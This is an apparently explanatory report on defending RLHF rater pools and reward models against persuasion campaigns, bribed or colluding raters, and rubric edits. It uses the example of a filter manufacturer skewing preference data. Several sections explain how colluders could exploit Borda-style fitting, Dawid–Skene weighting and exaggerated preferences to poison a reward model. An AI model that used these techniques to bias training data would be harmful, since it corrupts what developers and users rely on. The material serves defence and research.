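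Some research teams repeat the checks once work has begun. The plan for *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* requires more than 80% agreement with the trial's coordinators and repeats the procedure every four to six months. In *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy*, two raters compared their scores on every fifth video and discussed the differences but did not change the scores, which kept the ratings independent.

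Discussion can also create rules that are never added to the guide. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors scored the same five conversations alone, then met with a moderator to agree on how to read ambiguous parts of the rubric. They left the rubric's written descriptions unchanged and took only informal notes. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that if annotators need training, the guidelines have gaps, and that whatever the training teaches should be added to them. Unwritten rules also matter for security, because nobody outside the meeting can review them.

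### Telling a harsh rater from a poor answer

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 5, and one gives an average of 2.5 while another gives 3.5. The first may be harsher or may have received worse answers. A simple model separates the two:

score = quality of the answer − severity of the rater + noise

Suppose one rater's average score is 1 point lower than another's. On 20 answers that both have scored, their averages are 2.8 and 3.4. Answer quality can't explain that difference, so the first rater is about 0.6 points harsher, and the other 0.4 points of the gap come from differences in the answers they were given. If the noise in each score is typically 0.8 points, the estimate of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.5, so 20 shared answers are barely enough to show that the first rater is harsher. Raters with no answers in common can still be compared through a third rater who shares some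 with each.

Exam boards use a more elaborate version called the many-facet Rasch model. In *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model*, the log-odds of a candidate getting a given score rather than the one below it equal the candidate's ability minus the sum of the difficulty of the item and task, the severity of the grader, and a threshold for that score.

Both models measure severity only relative to other raters. If every rater becomes one point harsher, the scores look exactly as they would if every answer had become one point worse. The grader analysis set the centre of each scale to zero at all three exam sittings, so it is good at detecting a grader who has moved away from colleagues but cannot detect a shift that all graders share. A campaign that reaches the whole rater pool would cause such a shared shift.

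General harshness matters less in preference comparisons, because a harsh rater marks down both answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both ways. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the very top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more closely when they compared pairs. What survives in comparisons is a leaning towards one kind of answer:

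P(filter answer chosen) = σ(reward gap + rater's leaning)

If most raters choose the filter answer in 30% of shared pairs and one rater chooses it in 50%, that rater's leaning is about 0.85, provided the pairs are about equally close. The number can't be used to tell whether the rater has been swayed or favors the filter answer because they grew up with bad water.

### How much training helps, and for how long

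Short training can teach people a scoring scale. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 public-health professors to watch an 11-minute video about scoring grant proposals or not. Those who watched it matched descriptions to the correct scores 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and their reliability was 0.89 rather than 0.61. Experienced reviewers needed the video as much as novices did. But the test, which the researchers call a best case, came straight after the video and used four one-sentence descriptions taken from the official criteria, not real proposals.

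Results from harder tasks vary a good deal. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, training raised reliability from 0.04 to 0.64. Davis (2014) found that training made speaking-test raters agree more with each other and with reference scores, while further experience added little. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects, with the clearest benefits for borderline performances. In one of those studies, some examiners received two and a half hours of training, but their reliability had not significantly improved when they rescored the same videos two months later.

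The best evidence that training lasts comes from *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, which followed 315 practitioners who assessed young people. Their total scores had an average correlation of 0.990 with the reference scores at first, 0.989 after a year and 0.986 after three. However, only 193 remained in the three-year figures, and those who stayed may have been the better raters. Correlation also does not measure severity, so a rater who scores everyone a point too low can still correlate perfectly with the reference scores.

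Severity seems harder to change. *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm* reports that a consensus meeting reduced the differences between harsh and lenient clinicians, but the same pattern was still visible about five months later. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, by Eckes, found that language examiners differed strongly in severity even though each was fairly consistent. A programme should therefore train raters in the rules and adjust their scores for stable harshness, which is fairer than repeatedly retraining or dismissing harsh raters. It should recalibrate raters whenever the guide changes, without waiting for the next scheduled session.

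### The guide as a means of influence

A successful calibration programme moves every rater in the direction its author chooses, so an interested party that could add one sentence to the guide would not need to find raters to persuade. For example, the instruction "prefer answers that give the user something to do today" doesn't mention filters, but if it made every rater 20 percentage points more likely to choose the filter answer, it would change 120 of the 600 filter comparisons in the earlier example, enough for the manufacturer to reach a tie. Robust averages, which limit the effect of extreme ratings, would not help because no rating would be extreme.

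People's stated preferences respond to much smaller changes than that. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants a game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. A person could judge a route by the points collected along it, or by how far its moves fell short of the best available. The researchers tried to push people towards one standard or the other without changing the game's scoring.

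Participants' choices shifted towards a standard when its figure was displayed beside each route, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to apply either standard also worked. When participants then moved to a new game, they kept the shift towards counting points but not the shift towards judging decisions. The researchers suspect that the standard for judging decisions was too tiring to calculate.

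Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards counting points, but asking about "better decision-making" produced no significant change. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question intended to promote one standard significantly moved people towards another. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and choosing between routes on a grid is different from judging answers about drinking water. Still, the last result suggests that people who write rating guides may not know which way a new sentence will move raters.

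Even the layout of a labelling page can affect the labels and the models trained on them. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five randomly assigned layouts with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. People marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both labels were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions, though their accuracy at detecting offensive language varied by only three percentage points.

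Worked examples need as much scrutiny as rules. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined 14 language benchmarks and found that crowd workers reproduced patterns from the examples in their instructions. If both of a guide's examples about water happen to end by recommending a filter, raters may learn that good answers should recommend one.

Changes to rater guides have already caused political disputes. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* describes two versions of a guide that contractors at the vendor TransPerfect used to evaluate Apple's models. According to Politico, the March 2025 version removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added vaccines, elections and diversity policies to a list of sensitive topics. Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach "completely false", but did not deny the specific edits. TransPerfect said it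 had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. CBS News recounts a Business Insider finding that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, instructed human tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Under the same instructions, Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias.

Neither case shows that an outside party wrote the instructions, and a developer is entitled to tell raters what it wants. But outsiders can't tell from the two companies' statements whether 70 updates changed a policy. To find out, they would need the old text, the new text and a measurement of what raters did under each.

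### Controlling changes to the guide

The programme should number every version of the guide and store that number with each rating. The record of each change should include who asked for it, who wrote it, the reason and the topics it might affect. Training slides, worked examples and answers to raters' questions should be numbered and recorded in the same way. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a paper on AI annotators, recommends that researchers also report the presentation format and collection date.

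Before a change takes effect, people with different interests should read it. For the filter rules, these reviewers could include a water chemist, a consumer advocate and a rater. For a disputed law, they need to include both supporters and opponents. Reviewers should see the examples as well as the rules. They should also publish their objections, or at least record them, because reviewers offer little protection if managers can silently overrule them.

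Reading alone will miss some effects, so the programme should also test the change by giving the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one using the old guide and the other the new. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* explains why this comparison is necessary. Repeating one design shows whether its results can be reproduced, but not whether they would hold under another reasonable design. With 400 independent ratings under each version, the test can miss effects smaller than about seven percentage points, and these may add up. If 20 of 70 updates each moved choices by one point in the same direction, each test would probably miss the effect, but together the updates would move choices by 20 points. The programme should therefore compare the current guide with a much older one once or twice a year.

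*Don't Blame the Annotator* recommends showing each worker a different random sample of examples from a large, varied pool, which limits the influence of any one example. The paper also suggests drawing examples from data already collected. This is riskier when raters are the target of a persuasion campaign, because labels the campaign has influenced could be used to train the next group. Someone should check each example against evidence before it enters the pool.

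### Anchor items and a reserve panel

An anchor item is one that raters judge repeatedly over time to reveal changes in their standards. *Protocol*, the plan for a trial of seating for children with cerebral palsy, includes a simple form of this, in which the assessors score their training videos again at the end. That can catch a clinician whose standards have slipped. It is less likely to detect a persuasion campaign, because raters may remember the answers they learned in training and repeat them whatever they now believe, so anchor items should never appear in training.

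The programme chooses the topics from its threat assessment and collects the first ratings before any campaign is known to have begun. For water filters, it might use 40 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair recommending a filter and the other recommending testing the water first. It also needs pairs on subjects that no interested party is likely to care about, such as how to store bread. The text, layout and time limit stay the same in every period.

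Raters should see the work in random order. *Marking consistency over time* cites a finding that markers judged weaker work more harshly right after seeing good work, so an anchor pair that always followed an excellent answer could make a rater's standards seem to have changed when they had not.

A reserve panel is a second group of raters who judge the same anchor pairs on the same schedule as the main pool. The programme recruits them separately, ideally through another vendor, and keeps them out of the main pool's forums and training sessions. They should resemble the main pool in age, region and knowledge, or the two groups may react differently to the same news. Half can keep using the previous version of the guide, which helps separate the effect of new instructions from that of outside events. At five minutes a pair and $15 an hour, 400 judgments cost about $500 in wages.

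### How large a fall is enough

Suppose 70% of judgments on the filter anchors matched the original majority choice in March, and 60% match it in June. Whether this could easily be chance depends on the number of judgments. For n independent judgments in each period:

z = (0.70 − 0.60) / √(0.70 × 0.30 / n + 0.60 × 0.40 / n)

With 400 judgments in each period, z is about 3. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 0.3% of the time. With 100 judgments in each period, z is about 1.5, and the probability rises to about 14%.

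A strict threshold reduces false alarms but also misses real changes. If the true fall is ten points, a programme that takes 400 judgments and acts only when z reaches 3 will miss it about half the time. Even that threshold would produce about three false alarms a year in a programme that checks 20 topics every week, because it makes 1,040 comparisons in that time. A sensible compromise is to collect a second sample when z passes 2, and to hold back ratings only if the new sample confirms the change.

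The formula also assumes that each judgment is independent, which is seldom true when one person supplies many of them. A rater who dislikes filters will tend to choose the same side in every filter pair, so the twentieth judgment adds less than the first. The usual correction is:

effective number = judgments / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of judgments per rater, and ρ measures how alike one rater's judgments are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 100 raters judge four anchor pairs each and ρ is 0.1, the 400 judgments carry as much information as about 308 independent ones, and z falls to 2.6. If 20 raters judge 20 pairs each, the equivalent is about 138, and z falls below 1.8. Kern and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their tests, and a rating programme should do the same. With 100 raters judging four pairs each per period, a set of 40 anchor pairs also lasts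 ten periods before anyone has to see a pair twice.

When the same raters take part in both periods, the programme can instead calculate each person's change and count it as one observation. This removes stable differences in how harshly raters judge, but 20 raters then provide only 20 observations, however many pairs they judge. One person's changed answer is very little evidence of a campaign, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often contradict themselves without one.

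Comparing the two panels takes even more data. If the main pool falls from 70% to 60% while the reserve panel falls from 70% to 69%, the changes differ by nine percentage points. With 400 independent judgments from each panel in each period, z is about 1.9. Reaching a z of 3 would take nearly 1,000 judgments per panel per period.

### A campaign or a change of opinion

The pattern across panels and topics suggests where to look first.

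| Main pool on filters | Reserve panel on filters | Main pool on other topics | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Steady | Steady | Bribes, vendor staff, trainers and raters' forums |
| Shifts | Shifts | Steady | News, advertising and new evidence about water |
| Shifts | Steady | Shifts | Pay, time limits, software and changes in who is rating |
| Shifts under the new guide only | Shifts under the new guide only | May shift | The new rules and examples |

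The second row covers both a national advertising campaign and an honest change in public opinion. The programme cannot tell these apart statistically, so it has to use the full-information test described earlier and give a fresh group the laboratory results on tap water. If that group also favours filters, the programme should update its anchor pairs instead of keeping the choice raters made in March.

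A sudden shift in ratings just after paid advertisements begin, with raters repeating the same unusual phrase in their written reasons, looks more like the result of a campaign than a slow change across many groups does. But a real contamination scandal can also change opinion overnight, and people often repeat phrases from accurate news reports, so the investigator still has to find out who supplied the message and whether it was true.

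When raters' opinions on a disputed law shift, the programme can only check whether they have the facts right and whether anyone hid their role in the argument. If neither check finds a problem, managers should accept the change, because restoring the old majority just because they preferred it would make them an interested party themselves.

### Repairing the data and the model

Once a second sample confirms the shift and the investigation points to a campaign, the programme should set aside the main pool's ratings on the topic since the last clean period. It should not delete them, because investigators may need them and the suspicion may prove wrong. A new panel should then judge the same pairs without seeing the earlier choices or knowing which answer the campaign favoured.

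The developer next trains one reward model on the original ratings and another on the replacements. The reward gap on the affected topic is a better way to compare them than overall accuracy, which the earlier experiments on corrupted labels showed to be a poor measure. If 70% of raters prefer the answer that recommends testing first, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85. At 60% it is 0.41, so a ten-point fall roughly halves the gap.

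The suspect model's own scores don't reveal corruption either. When Wu used corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, all of them gave higher scores as the number of answers grew. But when half the labels had been swapped at random, scores from a clean reward model showed no improvement in the chosen answers. Wu could detect corruption of just 10% by comparing several training runs, but such methods need either a clean reference or the money to train many models. A programme should therefore archive a reward model from before each sensitive period. It should also compare answers about air purifiers and food supplements, in case the preference has spread.

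Correcting the reward model does not correct a language model that has already been trained on the affected ratings. The developer has to retrain the language model from a version that predates those ratings, then have judges compare the old and new models' answers without telling them which is which.

Teams should set rules for excluding raters before anyone knows how an exclusion would change the result. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) offers a good model of this. A separate team managed 46 contractors behind an information barrier and could exclude people only on grounds unrelated to the measures being compared. It excluded one further contractor, and the paper reports that restoring that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. One of the permitted grounds, low agreement with other annotators, would be dangerous after a persuasion campaign, because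 the raters who disagree with a swayed majority may be the ones the campaign failed to reach.

Like pooled spot checks, anchor results are much weaker evidence about an individual rater than about a pool. In the example, 40% of judgments went against the original choice in June, up from 30% in March, so roughly three of every four raters who chose the filter answer in June would probably have chosen it anyway. The programme can justify replacing all their ratings on the topic, but not accusing any of them. If it suspects someone of taking a bribe, it needs evidence such as a payment or a message. Before ending the contract, it should show the rater that evidence and let someone outside the investigating team hear the reply.

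## Combining ratings so that an organised minority cannot decide

A programme that cannot prove who took a bribe can still limit the bribe's effect on the combined rating by choosing how to combine the scores. Suppose seven honest raters score an answer about water filters from 1 to 10, giving it 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Their mean is 4. If three colluding raters each add a 10, the mean rises to 5.8, but the median, the middle score when the scores are in order, stays at 4.

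If nobody colludes but a campaign persuades all seven honest raters to score the answer one point higher, the median rises to 5 along with the mean. Seven unpersuaded raters might give the same scores to a slightly better answer, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. A good rule for combining ratings can keep an organised minority from deciding the result, but it can't correct for persuasion that has reached most of the pool.

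### Means, medians and trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops a set number of the lowest and highest scores and averages the rest. The table drops three from each end.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters who roughly agree: 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| The same raters plus three 10s | 5.8 | 4 | 4.25 |
| The same raters after persuasion, without the 10s | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
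| Honest raters who disagree: 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 6, 6 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| The same divided raters plus three 10s | 5.8 | 6 | 5.5 |

As long as colluders make up less than half the panel, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. This protects the result well when the honest scores run from 3 to 5, but less well when honest raters disagree and the range is wide. In the last row, the three 10s move the median slightly further than the mean. The median is therefore least reliable on contested topics, where an interested party has most to gain.

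*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) considers how to combine five judges' scores for an athlete when some of the judges may have taken bribes. It proves that a trimmed mean, which means dropping the k lowest and k highest reports and averaging the rest, minimises the worst-case regret when the question has a true-or-false answer, the honest experts are equally accurate, and up to k adversaries know the truth and everyone else's reports. Regret is the rule's extra error compared with someone who knew what the honest experts had reported and how their reports were related to the truth.

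The result holds only while the adversaries' share, γ, stays below a limit that depends on how informative the honest experts are. Below that limit, the part of the regret due to the adversaries grows roughly as γ / (1 − 2γ) however many experts there are, so doubling the panel doesn't reduce it if the number of bribed judges doubles too. Raising the adversaries' share from 10% to 30% increases this ratio sixfold, from 0.125 to 0.75.

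Medians and trimmed averages help less with preference comparisons. When each rater picks A or B, the median is the majority choice, and trimming makes a split look more decisive than it was. If six of ten raters choose the filter answer, removing three votes from each side leaves three against one, which raises that answer's share from 60% to 75%. That may be sensible when the question has a true answer, but it misleads a developer who wants to know how divided people are.

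### How a reward model counts votes

Many programmes collect only one rating per pair of answers, so they cannot take a median. The developer combines the ratings later, when fitting the reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that this fitting often amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, even when the developer never meant to choose a voting rule. Under the Borda count, an answer earns one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it.

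The Borda count gives voters a reason to lie. Suppose a user is worried about lead, and the model could advise testing the water, buying a filter or boiling the water. Three raters rank testing first, the filter second and boiling last. Two rank the filter first, testing second and boiling last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, testing gets 8 points, the filter 7 and boiling none. If the two filter supporters falsely rank boiling above testing, testing falls to 6 points and the filter wins with 7.

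Those two raters changed no comparison that involved the filter, so an auditor who checked only those comparisons would find nothing wrong. A programme should therefore also audit comparisons between the filter's rivals. Here a gold question would expose the lie, because boiling does not remove lead. The arithmetic also holds for a reward model if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the model can give each answer any reward.

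### Learning whom to trust

Another approach is to give more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which estimates the correct answers and the raters' accuracy together. A simplified version for two answers works like this:

1. Take the majority choice on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Calculate how often each rater chose the provisional answer, and treat that share, p, as the rater's accuracy.
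3. Count the votes again, giving each rater's vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new answers until they stop changing.

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one good rater can outvote five mediocre ones. The full model works with probabilities instead of firm answers. It also keeps a confusion matrix for each rater, which is a table of how often they give each response when each answer is correct.

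The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If they do, two raters who agree unusually often are probably both accurate. But colluders agree because they have arranged to, so the method wrongly treats them as accurate.

In a small example, four honest raters and three colluders judge water comparisons in which answer A is always better. Each honest rater picks A 70% of the time, and the colluders always pick B, the filter answer. The colluders win the first majority vote whenever at least one honest rater picks B, which happens on 76% of items. Judged against those provisional answers, the colluders look 76% accurate and the honest raters 54%. Each colluder therefore gets a weight of 1.15 and each honest rater 0.16, for group totals of about 3.5 and 0.6. From the second round on, the colluders win every item. The honest raters now look only 30% accurate, so their weights turn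 negative and the method counts their votes for A as evidence for B.

Colluders who cheat on only some items can build trust by answering the rest correctly. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators sorting 5,000 items into three classes. The adversaries agreed on the same wrong answer for half the items and answered the rest correctly. As the number of adversaries grew, Dawid–Skene's accuracy fell quickly to about 50%, while the accuracy of a plain majority vote declined more slowly. Dawid–Skene did worse because the adversaries' correct answers on one half of the items gave them extra weight on the other half.

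*RDPP-TD* (2025) found something similar in crowdsensing, where many people contribute measurements. A plain mean beat a standard reliability-weighting method when 20% or 40% of participants colluded, but at higher shares the mean, the median and the weighting method all failed. The paper's own method, which also uses participants' reputations, held up better but weakened when the colluders had good reputations. As noted earlier, accounts that cheat only on filters may be among the most trusted.

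Some published tests are less demanding than a campaign would be. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), a weighted vote handled colluders better than a simple majority did, even as the researchers raised the share of bad labels to half. But those colluders all gave the same randomly chosen label and answered every task, which made them much easier to spot than people who are wrong about only one subject.

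Traganitis and Giannakis propose looking for the colluders directly. Their method calculates how often each pair of annotators agrees, splits the annotators into two groups with different patterns of agreement, and treats the group that contains one known trustworthy person as honest. It beat the other methods in most of their tests, sometimes even when adversaries were the majority. But when adversaries imitated ordinary mistakes and corrupted only a small share of the items, it put everyone in one group and detected nobody. Water comparisons make up only 1% of the dataset in the running example, so a programme should run this analysis separately on each topic in its threat assessment, although each rater may then have too few ratings for it to work well.

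### Building on a few trusted judgments

One trusted person helps because ratings alone may not reveal which group is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a manager can use ratings to pick out the best items in a large collection if the manager personally judges a modest number of them. This works even if most of the raters are adversaries who collude and know exactly how the honest raters behave.

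The proof requires a share α of the raters to be reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and on average rank items roughly as the manager would, though they may be harsher or more lenient. The programme must also assign items at random, and the manager should judge items only after everyone else has finished, so that adversaries cannot adapt to those judgments.

The reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large group. If α is a quarter, at most four separate groups can be that large. The manager compares each group's opinions with a few trusted judgments and keeps the group that matches. In practice two raters seldom see the same items, so the algorithm first fills the gaps in the table of ratings by looking for a completed table in which many rows are nearly alike. It also limits how many items each rater can endorse. Without that limit, someone who gave top marks to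 half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only the best tenth.

The manager's own judgments are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Adversaries could copy the honest raters' pattern of agreement but swap which items they rate as good and bad. Both groups would then look equally coherent, and only someone who had examined the items could tell which group was right.

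Suppose the manager wants the best share β of the items and will accept an average quality up to ε below the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constant factors, the theorem guarantees this with 99% probability if there are as many raters as items and:

ratings per rater ≥ 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

manager's judgments ≥ log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²)

Surprisingly, neither the number of judgments the manager needs nor the number of ratings each rater must give grows with the size of the collection. With 40% of raters reliable, half the items wanted and a tolerance of 0.1, the manager needs about 800 judgments. But by the same formula, each rater must give more than 300,000 ratings, which nobody could do. Steinhardt and colleagues say this requirement is probably higher than necessary, so the theorem is better read as proof that the approach can work than as a guide to applying it.

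A programme can use the same approach on a smaller scale. It groups raters by their choices on water comparisons and has a specialist judge 50 random pairs without seeing anyone's ratings. If one group agrees with the specialist on 80% of the pairs and another on 50%, the gap is unlikely to be chance. This gives the specialist a lot of power, so the earlier precautions about auditors apply here too. The approach also offers little protection once persuasion has reached the reliable raters, because they then all make the same mistake, and the specialist may have seen the same advertisements.

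### When a rater gains by lying

Even without outside persuasion, a rater may misreport their preferences because they want the finished model to share their opinions. A rule for combining ratings is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two training methods designed for raters with different preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

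In their example, one rater changes the result by exaggerating. Suppose ten raters each value accuracy a little, and only answer A is accurate. Answer B has an elaborate table that nobody cares about and briefly mentions a filter that an eleventh rater slightly likes. The eleventh rater pretends to care passionately about tables. If the ten honest raters each give A a reward of 0.1, A totals 1. The eleventh rater can claim a reward of just over 1 for B, so the method chooses B, even though it is worth almost nothing to the group.

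Raters who only click on A or B can still exaggerate, because the Bradley–Terry model infers strength of feeling from consistency. A rater with a reward gap of 0.1 picks the preferred answer about 52% of the time, and one with a gap of 1 picks it about 73% of the time. So the eleventh rater only has to choose tables more consistently than the others choose accuracy. This attack also depends on letting one rater claim as much intensity as the other ten combined, so capping each rater's influence would weaken it.

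Making the rule strategyproof can reduce the total benefit it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, when there are three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide or restrict the outcome to a fixed pair.

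An example with 100 raters, one of whom always decides, shows where the factor of k comes from. The decider likes answer A slightly more than answer B, while the other 99 love B and get nothing from A. The rule picks A, which benefits only the decider, even though B would benefit all 100 almost fully. It cannot take account of how slight the decider's preference is without giving raters a reason to misstate their preferences. Picking the decider at random doesn't solve the problem, because if everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice, the rule will almost never pick the compromise that suits them all.

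This is a worst case, and a real programme with 100 raters would not normally lose 99% of the benefit. But without further assumptions, no vendor can deliver a rule that is both fully strategyproof and always close to the best outcome.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of rewards that best explains a rater's choices. The algorithm estimates separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as accuracy or caution, and takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

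Combining ratings by their median rather than their mean removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five raters value a filter recommendation at −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. The median is −1, so the model avoids recommending filters. If the last rater claims a value of 100, the mean jumps from −0.2 to 19.4, but the median stays at −1, as it would whatever that rater reported. With other numbers, a rater above the median might be able to lower it by reporting a value below it, but that would move the model further from what that rater wants.

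With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the temptation. The loss to the group is at most on the order of:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term level, a programme that doubles its raters must give each of them four times as many comparisons. With ten features, 100 raters and 1,000 comparisons each, the second term is 10 before constant factors, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

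The method also assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. In real models, changing one feature often changes others. Training for caution, for example, may also produce longer answers. The guarantee also covers only a single rater who changes their report while everyone else's stays fixed.

A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), suggests that exaggeration is a large part of the problem. According to the paper, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that votes on each issue separately if raters can change which answer they choose but not how consistently they choose it. But real choices are not always separable. In the Borda example, two raters gained without exaggerating, because the three pieces of advice competed for one place.

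A strategyproof rule removes a rater's own reason to lie. It doesn't deter bribed raters, because the manufacturer pays them whatever the model ends up doing, or persuaded raters, because they are giving their honest opinion.

### Defending against a limited budget

Some developers collect new comparisons while the model is still learning, a setting called online RLHF. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues offer a defence that works if the attacker can change at most C of the m comparisons collected for each option. They point out that no algorithm can help if there is no limit on how many the attacker can change.

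The defence collects enough comparisons to swamp the altered ones and then adjusts each option's average win rate upwards:

adjusted rate = average + γ(1 − average), where γ = C / (C + m)

With ten altered comparisons allowed and 90 collected, γ is 0.1. An observed win rate of 40% becomes 46%, and one of 90% becomes 91%. The order of the options does not change, but those with low scores get the largest increase because an attacker may have caused those scores. The learner then tries these options again instead of abandoning them.

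In a simulation, an agent moved around a small grid where going right earned the highest reward, while an attacker altered comparisons to make it go down. With the defence, the agent made the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as with no attack. This result is weaker than it sounds because, at the reported settings, the formulas require about 8 trillion simulated comparisons per option, and the attacker changes fewer than one in a million of them.

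A fixed budget describes bribery better than persuasion. If the manufacturer can afford 50 false ratings, collecting more honest ones dilutes them. But a campaign that has swayed a tenth of the pool will also affect about a tenth of any new ratings, so C grows with m and collecting more ratings does not dilute the campaign's effect.

### Scoring raters without known answers

Gold questions and trusted judgments are expensive, and on some subjects no correct answer exists. Peer prediction tries to do without them. Researchers introduced it in 2005 as a way to reward people according to how well their answers predict other people's. Raters paid simply to agree could all choose A every time, so a later version, called correlated agreement, compares two rates:

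score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

The score for two raters is how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often one rater's answer matches the other's answer to an unrelated question. Two raters who always choose A match every time in both comparisons, so they score 0. A rater who clicks at random also scores 0 on average. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time, on questions where A and B are equally often correct, match 68% of the time on shared questions and 50% of the time across unrelated ones, so they score 0.18.

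This version fails when raters copy the same chatbot. If the chatbot picks A half the time, the copiers agree on every shared question and on half the unrelated ones, so they score 0.5, well above the careful raters. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, fix this by having the programme also ask a chatbot the questions and calculate the score separately for each group of questions that got the same chatbot answer. Perfect copiers agree on every question within a group, shared or not, so they score 0. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the careful raters still score about 0.15, because their ratings contain information that the chatbot's answers do not.

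Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the human raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that each method ranked a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheat, where guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the percentage that each method fell below in a tenth of trials.

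| Method | Average | Exceeded in nine trials out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid–Skene | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| The same, allowing for the chatbot's answers | 85% | 77% |

The method worked best when the programme queried the same model that the cheats had used. It usually beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the programme put only half the questions to the chatbot. Dawid–Skene and similar methods often did better when there were no copiers. Some original raters scored below the average cheat, so a low score justifies a second look but not dismissal.

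The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. The method could catch every kind of cheating only if the programme's chatbot answers accounted for all the similarity between copied answers. In tests, separate answers from the same model remained correlated even after allowing for the programme's answers. The method can therefore catch people who copy or click at random, but not someone who forms their own opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. The five models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old now, which matters because the more closely a chatbot's choices resemble those of careful raters, the harder it is to tell them apart.

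Ordinary peer prediction rewards a successful campaign, because swayed raters predict one another well. A programme could adapt the newer method by grouping questions by which side the filter answer is on, instead of by what a chatbot said. Raters who always choose the filter would then score 0, while those who respond to the test results would score higher. Zhang and colleagues did not test this use, and an obvious flaw is that someone who sincerely believes every household needs a filter would also score 0.

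### When the bloc is a real minority

Methods that discount blocs of raters who agree with one another and disagree with everyone else can also discount a community with a shared experience. Suppose 12% of the raters come from towns with lead pipes and choose the answer that recommends a filter in 80% of pairs, while most other raters usually choose the answer that recommends testing first. If the consensus is always to test first, Dawid–Skene estimates the townspeople's accuracy at 20% and gives them negative weights, so each of their votes for a filter counts as evidence against it.

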